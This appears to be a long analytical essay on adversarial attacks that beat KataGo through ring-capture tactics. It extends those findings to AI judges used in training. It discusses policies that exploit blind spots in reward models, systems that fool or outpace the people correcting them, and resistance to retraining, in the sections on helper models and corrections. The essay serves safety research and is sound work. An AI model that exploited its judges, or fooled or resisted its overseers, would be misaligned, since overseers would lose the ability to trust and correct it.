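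KataGo learned by playing against itself. An adversary program played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. It used KataGo's network to predict the replies to its moves. An untrained adversary would lose every game to KataGo and learn little about winning, so the researchers started it against an early, weaker version. Whenever it won often enough, they switched it to a stronger version or one that searched more.

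The first adversary won by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass when passing ended the game and lost it. The researchers blocked this tactic with a hand-written rule and trained a second adversary, using about 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo.

The second adversary places a small group that looks dead and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of connected stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 percent, and this estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. In one game, KataGo could have saved its ring as late as move 189, with a move that a player with only a few months' experience might find.

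This adversary won all 1,000 games against KataGo playing without search and 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo using 4,096 visits. In samples of 50 games, it won 82 percent against a million visits and 72 percent against 10 million, at which KataGo needs over an hour per move on a good home computer. Yet it plays Go badly. A novice on the research team beat it, and it had a novice's ranking after more than 2,300 games on a public server.

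Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the plan from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on the server, a version of KataGo, and also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically any opponent. The weakness therefore doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves that only a machine could find.

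### Attempts to defend the ring

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defenses. KataGo's developer had already adopted one, which started a small fraction of training games, initially 0.08 percent, from positions that contained rings. In another, the researchers alternately trained KataGo and an adversary for nine rounds, so that KataGo faced a new attack each round.

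The remaining defense changed the network's design. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from neighboring points at each step. The researchers replaced it with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, and trained the new program from scratch by self-play. It reached roughly the level of the best human players and won two of three games against professionals.

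Retrained versions of KataGo usually beat the attacks they had trained against. The researchers then trained a fresh adversary against each finished program.

| Program | Games won by an adversary trained against it |
|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defense | 97% at 4,096 visits, 72% at 10 million |
| KataGo in December 2023, some training on rings | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo in May 2024, more training on rings | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 |
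| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% at 65,536 visits |

All these adversaries won by capturing rings, though the rings differed in size and in what they enclosed. These differences hardly matter to a person, who can defend the same way each time by capturing the small group inside the ring before losing the ring.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a later network combining the two designs cut the original ring-building adversary's average success rate from 70.44 to 23.91 percent. The paper leaves other adversarial strategies to future work, so the figure measures resistance to a known attack, which KataGo's retraining had also provided.

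### Two explanations of the same mistake

KataGo may have no concept of a living group and may have learned only which groups usually survive. Rings may have been too rare in its training games to expose the difference. Tseng and colleagues lean toward this explanation when they write that Go programs fail to represent ring shapes, a feature that amateurs learn easily.

Alternatively, KataGo may have the concept but apply it through a procedure that fails for one shape. Its creator, David Wu, suggested that the network judges groups by a local method that doesn't extend to larger ones. Someone who counts dinner guests by going from neighbor to neighbor until she reaches the end will count correctly on a bench, but she may count some people twice at a round table. She still has the concept of number, and she will notice a mistake if she counts 19 people at a table for 12. A network that added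 up liberties from stone to stone might make a similar mistake on a ring of stones, though neither study shows that KataGo works this way.

A missing concept and a blind spot would both make KataGo lose its rings, so the losses alone can't show which one is responsible. Five other questions help distinguish them: whether the errors cover a class of cases that someone can describe, whether a repair extends to new cases, whether more thinking removes the error, whether independently built systems share it, and whether the right answer exists somewhere inside the system.

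### Where the errors stop

A comparison by Wang and colleagues counts against the idea that KataGo learned only a rough sign of survival, such as a group's size, and goes wrong whenever that sign is misleading. They took positions with a ring and broke the ring by changing or moving one or two stones. This left the best move and the fate of every group the same and changed the score by at most a point, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the original and altered positions very differently.

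The vision transformer behaved the same way on a small 11-by-11 board. Black was winning, but while White's ring was intact, the program gave White a 79.9 percent chance of winning on average. When Tseng and colleagues swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to a sensible 1.7 percent. White had almost the same number of stones in both positions, so the number of stones can't explain the mistake.

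The errors therefore form a class that is easy to describe, and the feature that defines it doesn't affect whether a group lives. This is evidence for a blind spot rather than a missing concept. A program that lacked the concept of life and death should also do badly on other difficult life-and-death questions, and KataGo could hardly play as well as it does if it got many of those wrong.

KataGo also has a weakness that doesn't involve rings. One adversary beat the December 2023 version in 91 percent of games at 512 visits by getting it to give away two stones for no benefit. KataGo could not recapture a stone, because Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier position, and one of the adversary's dead groups came back to life. This happened even though the network's input marks moves that this rule forbids. The attack became much less effective when KataGo searched more, and it depends on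 a different rule, so it may be a separate fault.

### Whether a repair carries over

A teacher can correct a novice's ring mistake with one explanation, that a ring lives or dies by the same rules as any other group. The explanation works for every ring because the novice already knows those rules. Retraining did not have this effect on KataGo, which learned to handle the rings in its training but then lost to others that people find no harder.

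After the nine rounds, KataGo could beat all the earlier adversaries. A new adversary, trained with less than 5 percent of the computation spent on KataGo, still won 81 percent of games at 512 visits. This counts against the idea that KataGo already understood living groups in general and only needed to connect that understanding to rings. It doesn't prove that the concept was missing, because training on one kind of ring after another could leave a faulty procedure in place. The repair also had some wider effect, since the same adversary won only 4 percent of games at 4,096 visits.

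A program can also lose less often without getting better at judging danger. Wang and colleagues noticed that, as one attack developed, an early version of KataGo began to lose to it less often than stronger versions did. They think the early version judged the danger no better but made many defensive moves when it was ahead, as beginners do when they can't tell which ones they need. A repair that only made KataGo play more defensively would look like progress in its win-loss record.

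### Whether more thinking removes the error

Wang and colleagues collected ten positions from games that KataGo had lost, each showing its last chance to win. KataGo chose a losing move in all ten with the original 1,600 visits, but found a winning move in eight with 500,000 visits. The vision transformer misjudged the small-board ring at 512 visits and judged it correctly at 2,048.

More search didn't always help KataGo. In five positions from games it had lost with a million search visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion. The adversary had also learned to hide its threat from deeper search. KataGo's last chance to escape came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture in games against an opponent that searched little, and 8.4 moves before it in games against one that searched a great deal.

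Correcting a mistake after a second look is good evidence of understanding in a person, but weaker evidence in KataGo, because its search can simply play out moves until the stones are captured. A program with no concept of a living group would also discover the capture if it searched far enough ahead. Failure to correct the mistake is equally ambiguous, because the network guides the search and may direct it away from the moves that threaten the ring. It would be more informative to know whether the network's own estimate of a ring ever becomes correct well before the capture.

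### Whether other systems make the same error

Without further training, the ring-building adversary won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low partly because the adversary was still predicting KataGo's replies. The best human players almost never beat either program. People have since used rings to beat several other leading programs. The vision transformer's losses suggest that convolutional networks are not the cause of this weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is training by self-play, in which a program plays only opponents that choose moves the same way it does.

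Not every error is shared in this way. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for inputs that a network treats as equivalent. They recorded the activity that a natural image produced at one stage of the network. Then they adjusted the pixels of a random-noise image until it produced nearly the same activity at that stage. Each later stage depends only on the one before it, so the network also gave both images the same label.

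Feather and colleagues did this with ten image networks and asked people to sort the resulting images into 16 categories. People could recognize images matched at early stages, but their accuracy was close to chance for images matched at the latest ones, many of which looked like noise. Two networks that recognized spoken words gave similar results. Other networks' success with an image was a good predictor of people's success with it, so other networks also tended to fail on images that people couldn't recognize. The researchers infer that each network has equivalences peculiar to it, in addition to those its task requires.

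A peculiarity of this kind is weak evidence about what the training task can teach, because other networks learned the task without it. By contrast, so many programs share the ring error that it probably comes from something in their common method of training. But that training could have left them all without the concept of a living group, or given them all the same faulty procedure for applying it. Most people see the Müller-Lyer lines as unequal even though they all have the concept of length, so a shared error doesn't show that the systems lack the concept.

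### Whether the right answer is inside

Wang and colleagues also compared the activity inside KataGo's network when a ring was complete and when it was broken. The network's 26th layer has 256 channels, each of which holds one number for every point on the board. A few of these channels differed strongly across the whole board between the two cases. The same channels had changed in a version of KataGo retrained on rings. They did not stand out when the researchers swapped a stone in a ring that was already broken.

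The network evidently registers whether a group forms a ring, but that doesn't show it also registers that a particular ring will die. To test for this, researchers could train a probe, a simple program that reads a network's internal activity, to predict which ordinary groups will die, and then apply it to rings. If the probe correctly predicted a ring's death while KataGo's own estimate treated the ring as safe, that would be strong evidence of a blind spot.

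Researchers would also have to change the pattern that the probe reads and check that KataGo's evaluations of ordinary groups changed too, since a network can carry information it doesn't use. Wang and colleagues' comparison doesn't include this test, and they caution that the channels they found may not be the underlying cause of the problem.

KataGo probably has more than a crude substitute for the concept of a living group, because it judges the group correctly as soon as the ring is broken. But it has less of the concept than a novice who has heard the rule once, because what it learns about one ring doesn't reliably carry over to the next. By Hills's standard, a ring is a similar case, since whether it lives or dies depends on the same reasons as for any other group. KataGo therefore seems to grasp living groups in most shapes but not all.

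### A judge of medical plans

The same tests also apply to a judge of value. In a hypothetical example, a hospital uses an AI judge to rate treatment plans from 1 to 10 for respect toward patients. In one plan, a woman who understands her condition has refused a sedative, and the staff intend to mix it into her food. The plan describes this as gentle support that spares her a distressing choice. The judge gives the plan a 9 and approves other coercive plans written in similarly caring language.

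The hospital can find where the errors stop by changing only the patient's answer, as the Go researchers changed only one stone. In one version she refuses the sedative, and in the other she accepts it and agrees to take it in her food. The hospital should write each version in both caring and plain language, as with the warm and flat care-home plans. It should also test cases involving restraint, surgery and threats to delay a discharge.

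The hospital could try to repair the judge by retraining it on a few plans about secret medication, then test it on plans about restraint and surgery. The test also needs plans that use caring language and that patients have accepted. Otherwise, a judge that had only learned to reject plans with caring language would appear to have learned about consent.

Longer reasoning would be more informative here than in Go. No rule determines whether a plan wrongs the patient, so the judge can't find out by playing the plan out, as it could with a Go position. If it corrects itself without a hint, it must be drawing on something it has learned about patients and refusals. The hospital must not mention consent in its instructions, since that would supply the answer. It can also try judges from other developers, preferably ones that used different raters and data.

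Finally, researchers could train a probe to detect refusals in plainly worded plans, then apply it to the caring ones. The table lists what each possible result would mean.

| Test | Counts for a missing concept | Counts for a blind spot | Leaves the matter open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extent of the errors | A refusal makes no difference in any wording | A refusal lowers the rating except in caring language | Errors are scattered and have nothing in common |
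| Repair | Only plans about secret medication improve | A few examples correct every kind of coercion, and accepted plans keep their ratings | All caring plans get lower ratings |
| Longer reasoning | The judge mentions the refusal and treats it as irrelevant | The judge raises the refusal unprompted and lowers only the coercive plans' ratings | The judge repeats its rating and never mentions the refusal |
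| Other judges | No result by itself | No result by itself | The error is shared, or it is not |
| Inside the network | Nothing distinguishes refusal from acceptance, even in plain plans | The pattern that lowers ratings of plain coercive plans is also present in caring ones, but something outweighs it | A probe detects the refusal, but changing the pattern doesn't affect any rating |

None of these results is decisive alone, but one is stronger evidence because of the reasoning behind Feather and colleagues' method. If a plan she refused and a plan she accepted produce identical activity throughout one stage of a network, no later stage can tell them apart. If this happens only with caring plans, the judge has misread those plans but may still understand refusal well. But the judge's ratings can't depend on her refusal at all if it happens with every plan.

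The results could also be mixed, as they are for KataGo. Suppose the judge respects refusals of surgery in any wording but ignores refusals of psychiatric drugs, even in plain language. It might have a blind spot, or it might have learned from its raters that psychiatric patients have no say, which would be a different and worse idea of respect. The hospital could show it two plans that differ only in the treatment refused and ask whether that difference justifies the different ratings. If the judge withdraws the higher rating, and doesn't withdraw correct ratings just as readily, it is treating the exception as a mistake. If it consistently defends the exception, the hospital has found a disagreement about patients' rights instead of a blind spot.

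## Can a judge understand values and still be unsafe to optimize against?

Suppose the hospital's tests show that the judge lowers a plan's rating when the patient refuses treatment, that it can explain why a refusal matters, and that its mistakes about plans written in caring language are a blind spot. The hospital may reasonably conclude that the judge understands respect for patients. It still has to decide whether to train a second model to write plans that the judge rates highly, and how hard to train it. A short calculation shows why the judge's understanding doesn't settle that decision.

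### The same judge under two searches

Let *V* be the true value of a plan, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so 0 is an average plan and 2 is better than about 98 percent of plans. The judge's score is *S* = *V* + *e*, where the error *e* is normal, independent of *V*, and has standard deviation 0.5. One plan in a million also has a fault that gives it the top score regardless of its value.

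Leaving the faulty plans aside, the expected true value of a plan with score *s* is

E[ *V* | *S* = *s* ] = *s* × 1² / (1² + 0.5²) = 0.8*s*.

The scores have a standard deviation of √1.25, or about 1.12. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest score among 100 plans averages about 2.8, and the plan with that score has an expected true value of about 2.2. The chance that the 100 plans include a faulty one is 0.01 percent.

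Ten million plans include ten faulty ones on average, and the chance that they include none is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. A faulty plan therefore almost certainly wins. Its score is unrelated to its true value, so its expected true value is about 0, the same as for a plan picked at random. If the judge made only the small normal errors, the winner's expected true value would be about 4.7.

| Plans compared | Chance that a faulty plan wins | Expected true value of the winner |
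|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 3.4 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 3.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1.6 |
| 10,000,000 | more than 99.99% | about 0 |

The judge is the same in every row, so by any definition it understands values as well with ten million plans as with a hundred. Yet choosing its favorite plan is sensible with a hundred plans and pointless with ten million. These numbers would fit a judge that relied on a shortcut just as well, as would the measured curves for reward models.

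The small errors, like random noise in a reward model, do little harm, and the true value keeps rising with more search until the rare faults start to determine which plan is chosen. An expected value of 0 assumes that faulty plans are no worse than others, so the search is merely wasted. If the fault favors harmful plans, such as ones that hide a patient's refusal, the hospital would do better to pick a plan at random. Training differs from comparing independent plans because it can reach a fault sooner by following a gradual rise in the score, or miss a fault that has no such rise leading to it.

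### Helpers that the main system can exploit

Adam Gleave and colleagues at FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, argue in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that most proposals for aligning AI depend on robustness. They distinguish the main system, which acts in the world, from the helper models that train or check it, such as an AI judge. If the main system can exploit its helpers, the proposal fails, whether a helper lacks a concept or has one with a blind spot.

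They expect such weaknesses to outlast large gains in ability. Their own evidence includes the attack on KataGo. They had chosen Go because they expected programs built to beat opponents to be unusually hard to exploit. They also note that making image recognition more robust reduces its accuracy. In 2022, a network with a leading defense classified 84 percent of unaltered photographs correctly, a level that undefended networks had reached four years earlier. Extra capacity, which Christiano hoped in 2018 would bring robustness, may therefore go toward accuracy first, which would leave the most capable systems of any given time among the more vulnerable.

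How much danger this creates depends on whether the main system can exploit the helper and whether anything pushes it to do so. Gleave and colleagues gave these ratings, which they describe as subjective.

| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| AI assistance for people who judge work too hard for them to check alone | Medium | High | High |
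| Imitating human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitating a model that consults copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Tools that only inspect the finished system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The incentive is high in the first two rows because training rewards whatever the helper approves, including its mistakes. Training a model to imitate human examples doesn't reward it for fooling anyone, but this method is limited to roughly human performance. An inspection tool gives no reward either. However, developers who adjust the training after every failed inspection are selecting systems that pass, and some may pass because the tool missed something.

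The argument doesn't require a judge to be correct in every case. Gleave and colleagues would call the problem solved if nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe, even if people could permanently trick it into giving them 10 percent more in a trade. In 2023 they put the chance of a solution before AI transforms society at 20 percent, of a later solution at 45 percent, and of no solution ever at 35 percent. They worried more about weaknesses in the helpers that are supposed to give a main system good aims than about weaknesses in a main system that already has them, because that system might be able to repair itself.

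### When an agent's own planning is the search

The search for a judge's mistakes can also happen while an agent plans its actions. In an online discussion, someone asked why safety properties should have to withstand an adversary if nobody is attacking the system. One reply was that the agent's own planning is the adversary. It describes an agent with one network that suggests actions, another that predicts their results and a third that estimates how good those results are. The agent simulates many sequences of actions and carries out the one with the highest estimate. If the third network greatly overrates some strange outcome, the agent will tend to find it, even though every part is working as designed.

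Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, drew a different lesson in a series of essays in 2022. In one, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural." He objects to building an agent that proposes plans and cares only about how a grader rates them. He points out that an agent that wants a very smart person to think its plan will produce many diamonds doesn't care about diamonds.

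He illustrates this with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. In one version, the boy cares only about how highly his mental model of his mother would rate his plans. At first he studies, but as he gets smarter, he notices that the model gives slightly higher ratings to plans that keep him near the gym teacher, whom his mother has a crush on. Eventually he finds that certain scribbles on a blackboard make the model return a rating of ten million. In the other version, the boy cares about working hard. He may misjudge a plan, but he has no reason to look for scribbles that the model would rate highly.

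Turner thinks this problem would arise for simple goals too. Someone who grades plans for picking five flowers knows exactly what five flowers are, but a clever enough planner could still find a plan that tricks her into giving it a top rating. Turner therefore agrees that graders will be exploitable, and he was about 95 percent confident that nobody would train one that is secure against a planner of similar intelligence. He concludes that developers should build agents that don't need a secure grader.

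In Turner's account, a value is a set of influences on decisions, not a score to maximize. A person who loves candy has thousands of small habits of noticing, wanting and buying it, and would still love candy without a few of them. Turner also imagines a considerate man who becomes violently angry whenever he enters one particular vacation home. If the man knows this about himself, he will stay away from the house. Similarly, an agent that wants diamonds and can think about its own thinking has a reason to avoid ideas that would fool it, because being fooled would get it fewer diamonds. Its values can have blind spots as long as the agent avoids them.

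Turner's argument has a limit that matters to the hospital, because Turner objects to agents whose goal is a high rating but not to using ratings in training to give an agent better goals. Even if the hospital's policy does not aim for high ratings, training will make evasive plans more common if the judge rates them highly. Turner's argument is about how an agent with good values would behave after training. Such an agent would not itself search for highly rated plans, but the training that produces it would still involve a search guided by the judge's ratings.

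### Replies to Turner

Several critics thought that the difficulty had only moved. One asked how the mother would make sure that her son learned to value the right thing. He might instead come to value challenging work, enroll in harder and harder courses, and get worse and worse grades. Likewise, a trainer who mistakes a picture of diamonds for real diamonds will reward an agent for producing pictures. That agent can then pursue pictures wholeheartedly, without fooling itself, and would consider this a good idea even though its developers see it as an exploit.

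Another exchange was about liemonds, imaginary objects that an agent's concept of a diamond includes by mistake and that are much easier to make in bulk than real diamonds. A defender of Turner's view argued that an agent rewarded in the past for real diamonds would study geology or visit jewelers, because those activities lead to diamonds, and would have no reason to look for gaps in its own concept. His opponent compared the agent to a person who values saving lives and thinks of uploading people's minds to a computer. Nobody's concern for human life developed around uploaded minds, but someone who thinks hard about saving lives may well consider them.

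The uploading example shows that a search genuinely aimed at a goal can reach cases where the concept gives an unreliable answer, but not that it will favor those cases. That depends largely on whether the agent plans toward what it has learned to want or toward whatever raises its own estimate of success. The two sides disagreed about which one advanced agents would do.

Others doubted that developers could limit planning without losing performance, since an agent that compares more plans may beat one that compares fewer. A system meant to match a whole society's achievements might need to search as much as a society does. People with ordinary motives do reason their way into cults and destructive ideologies, but Turner answered that other people had usually optimized those ideas to win followers. He also thought that an agent wastes effort by searching through plans that fool it and then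 defending itself against them.

A grader can also have more to work with than the finished plan. A critic proposed giving it the planner's reasoning and training history. Such a grader could reject any plan that would make the planner more intelligent without improving the grader to match. It would need to be right only about the plans this planner could find and would propose, not about every conceivable plan.

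Turner argues successfully that a safe agent doesn't need values that withstand every possible input. Developers who use a judge to instill the agent's values still need that judge to be reliable, but only about what the policy does during training, which covers far fewer cases than all the plans a superintelligent agent might consider.

### How closely do learned concepts match ours?

Liemonds are dangerous only if an agent's concept differs from ours in places that a search will reach. Zack Davis's 2024 dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* disputes how likely that is. Doomimir expects any concept learned from messy data to be full of accidents. Simplicia replies with a result about word2vec and FastText, two programs that turn each word into a list of numbers. They use different code and learned from different collections of text, and their numbers look unrelated. The resemblance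 appears when researchers choose some shared anchor words *a*₁ to *a*ₖ and describe every other word *w* by

( cos(*w*, *a*₁), cos(*w*, *a*₂), …, cos(*w*, *a*ₖ) ),

where the cosine measures how nearly two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Described this way, the two sets of words look extremely similar. The statistics of English seem to fix much of the structure, so a learned concept of kindness may be less arbitrary than Doomimir supposes.

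This is evidence that the two programs agree on ordinary vocabulary. They could still share errors about unusual cases, as the Go programs share an error about rings. Doomimir argues that systems optimized to look good to people can behave differently in situations where nobody has optimized them to look good, especially once they run their own searches, so his case doesn't depend on how they behave ordinarily.

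Davis returned to the question in March 2026 in *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution*. Anthropic uses the constitution to shape the character of its Claude models, and corrigibility is an AI's willingness to let its creators change its preferences. Davis calls it good news that language models act on such a nuanced understanding of human values, but doubts that their concepts match people's precisely enough to survive optimization. Claude and people might agree about what is good in the world as it is, but disagree about the improvements that a future Claude finds by searching hard. As Davis notes, Joe Carlsmith, who helped write the constitution, is aware of this problem. His essay *How Human-like Do Safe AI Motivations Need to Be?* has a section titled "Honesty and schmonesty".

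A small error in a model's concept of honesty could matter. For example, the concept might be correct except that it also counts an answer as honest if the truth appears somewhere in a footnote. Few ordinary answers have footnotes, so people would rarely notice the difference. But a policy trained to satisfy this concept could learn to write cheerful answers and put all the bad news in footnotes.

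Davis explains the worry by saying that the tails come apart, meaning that whatever scores highest on one measure is rarely the highest on a closely related one. This is true of the normal errors in the calculation above, yet the winner's true value kept rising as the search grew. A plan that is merely second best by human standards is not a disaster. The mismatch does serious harm only if the search reaches plans that the model's concept rates very highly and people would reject. We can't tell much about whether it will from how often two concepts agree, because concepts that agree on 95 percent of ordinary answers could both favor good plans under a hard search, while concepts that agree on 99.9 percent could disagree about footnotes.

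Davis also gives the counterargument that there is little reason to think human preferences would survive optimization either, which was Doomimir's point in 2023 about planners that hack human labelers. If a powerful search for plans that seem good to people would turn up as many bad ones as a search for plans that seem good to Claude, the problem may be the unlimited search rather than the use of a machine as supervisor.

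A model might even judge better than a typical person. Davis imagines that a correct description of morality is 100 bits long and that each person has a 10 percent chance of being wrong about each bit. The average person gets 90 bits right and has about a 1 in 38,000 chance (0.9¹⁰⁰) of getting them all right. But people make different errors, so a system that learned what most people think could avoid nearly all of them. If nine such people voted on every bit, the majority would have about a 91 percent chance of getting all 100 right. This result depends on the errors being independent, since asking more people won't correct errors that everyone in a society shares.

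Davis takes the case for an independent Claude seriously because of these considerations, but does not accept it. A system that reasons well about morality in words might stop acting on that reasoning as developers add new abilities through reinforcement learning, and people who hand over control may never get it back. Davis therefore wants the constitution to emphasize corrigibility more. If Claude thinks people are mistaken, it should try to convince them, but if it fails, it should not feel free to refuse.

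### What the success of AI feedback shows

Simplicia makes one argument from practice instead of theory. She asks why constitutional AI, Anthropic's version of AI feedback with written principles, works at all if models imitate human values only superficially. Davis's 2026 essay develops the argument. If the answers only seemed good, the process would amount to "an alien rating another alien." Yet such methods can outperform training on human rankings, which Davis takes as proof that learned representations of value can be robust enough for commercial products.

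One way to test this inference is to ask how well a judge with no grasp of value could do. Imagine one that rates plans only by the warmth of their wording, and assume that warmth and kindness are both normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.6 in natural plans. The expected kindness of its favorite among 100 plans is then

0.6 × 2.51 ≈ 1.5

standard deviations above average. People would notice the improvement and might credit the judge with understanding kindness. Even a correlation of 0.2 would produce a gain of half a standard deviation. To produce no gain at all, the judge's ratings would have to be unrelated to kindness.

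AI feedback could therefore work even if the judge relies on a shortcut. The success of AI feedback is good evidence against the extreme view in the remark about aliens, that the judge's ratings have nothing to do with what people value. It is much weaker evidence that the judge rates answers for the right reasons.

Outperforming human rankings doesn't close this gap. Hurried raters disagree with one another and with themselves, so a judge could beat them just by being consistent. If their ratings correlated at 0.5 with kindness, the judge that rewards warm wording would do better. The people who compare the finished models may like warm wording too. The policy also contributes to the result, because it was trained on a great deal of text about how kind people behave before any judge rated it. The judge may only need to favor some of what the policy can already write.

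In his answer to Simplicia, Doomimir concedes more than this, accepting that training will give an AI an accurate model of a nice person because the model helps it predict what people will approve of. He denies that this model will control the AI, just as your beliefs about what your boss wants don't control you. His objection is about what an AI cares about, not how well a judge understands niceness.

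The details of what AI feedback produces are better evidence of understanding than its overall success. Simplicia finds Claude preachy and condescending, and she thinks that is to be expected from principles chosen by a committee at a California company. If she is right about the cause, the labeling model applied those principles closely enough to reproduce their faults, which a preference for pleasant wording would not explain. Developers could test this by changing one principle, training a new policy, and checking whether it behaves differently in situations where that principle matters, including kinds of situations absent from training.

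Developers could also train two policies from the same starting model, one with an ordinary AI judge and the other with a crude program that counts warm phrases, and have people who know all the relevant facts compare the results. If the crude program produced most of the improvement, the success of AI feedback would be weak evidence that the judge understands human values. If it produced hardly any, the judge must be contributing something that warm phrases don't capture. The comparison would apply only to the amount of training the developers used. A judge that is robust enough for today's products has passed a test with that much search, but the calculation at the start of this section shows that passing guarantees little about a search a thousand times as large.

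### What limits, corrections and extra judges can repair

The simplest precaution is to compare fewer plans. In the calculation, comparing 10,000 instead of ten million reduces the chance of choosing a faulty one from near certainty to 1 percent. But the hospital has to know roughly how common the faults are to decide how many plans to compare. To be 95 percent confident that they affect fewer than one plan in a million, it would have to check about three million random plans and find no faults.

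The hospital can also limit its search without knowing the fault rate. It can generate ten million plans, keep the 1 percent with the highest scores, and pick one of those at random. About ten of the 100,000 finalists will be faulty, so the chance of picking a faulty one is 1 in 10,000. The expected true value of the choice is about 2.4, a little better than the best of 100. Whatever the judge's errors, any kind of plan can be at most 100 times as common among the finalists as it was among the original ten million.

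Researchers call this method quantilization. Turner asked where the original supply of plans comes from and how to choose the cutoff. If the plans come from a policy that has already trained against the judge, faulty ones may no longer be rare, and the guarantee offers little protection. The method also gives up the exceptional plans that a wide search might find, which could be the reason for using a powerful system. Limiting optimization in this way reduces the harm a judge's faults can do but does not correct them.

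Repeated human correction can remove these faults. Doctors inspect the winning plan, label it if it is bad, and retrain the judge. If each correction removes only the plan they inspected, they must reject about ten winners before a sound plan wins from a pool of ten million. The next pool will then contain about ten new faults. To reduce the chance of a faulty winner to 1 percent, corrections must eliminate 999 of every 1,000 faults.

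Understanding affects safety because a judge that understands why one plan is wrong may need only a few labels to correct a whole class of errors. KataGo's record is discouraging, since attackers could still beat the Go program with rings of stones after nine rounds of attack and retraining.

Correction also takes time. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* warns that the main system may find new exploits faster than people can respond, and it may learn to fool the people correcting it. The doctors have to inspect plans before anyone acts on them, because labeling a plan after it has been carried out doesn't help the patient. If the system they are correcting can resist retraining, the process depends on the corrigibility that Davis wants the constitution to emphasize.

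Using several judges works well when they make different mistakes. Suppose the hospital adds a second judge with the same fault rate and counts only the lower of the two scores. If their faults are independent, both judges wrongly give the top score to one plan in a trillion, and a pool of ten million has a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing such a plan. If the judges share a tenth of their faults, the pool will contain one such plan on average, and the chance of at least one returns to 63 percent. Even if they share only a hundredth, the chance is almost 10 percent.

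Judges from the same developer probably share far more than a hundredth, because they learn from similar text and raters. The hospital can make its judges less alike by giving one the whole plan, asking another only whether the patient agreed, and having a third predict what the patient would say about the treatment a month later. This helps if one of them notices what the others miss. A plan could still mislead every judge and the doctors, for instance if its summary includes a false claim that the patient consented and none of them can check with her.
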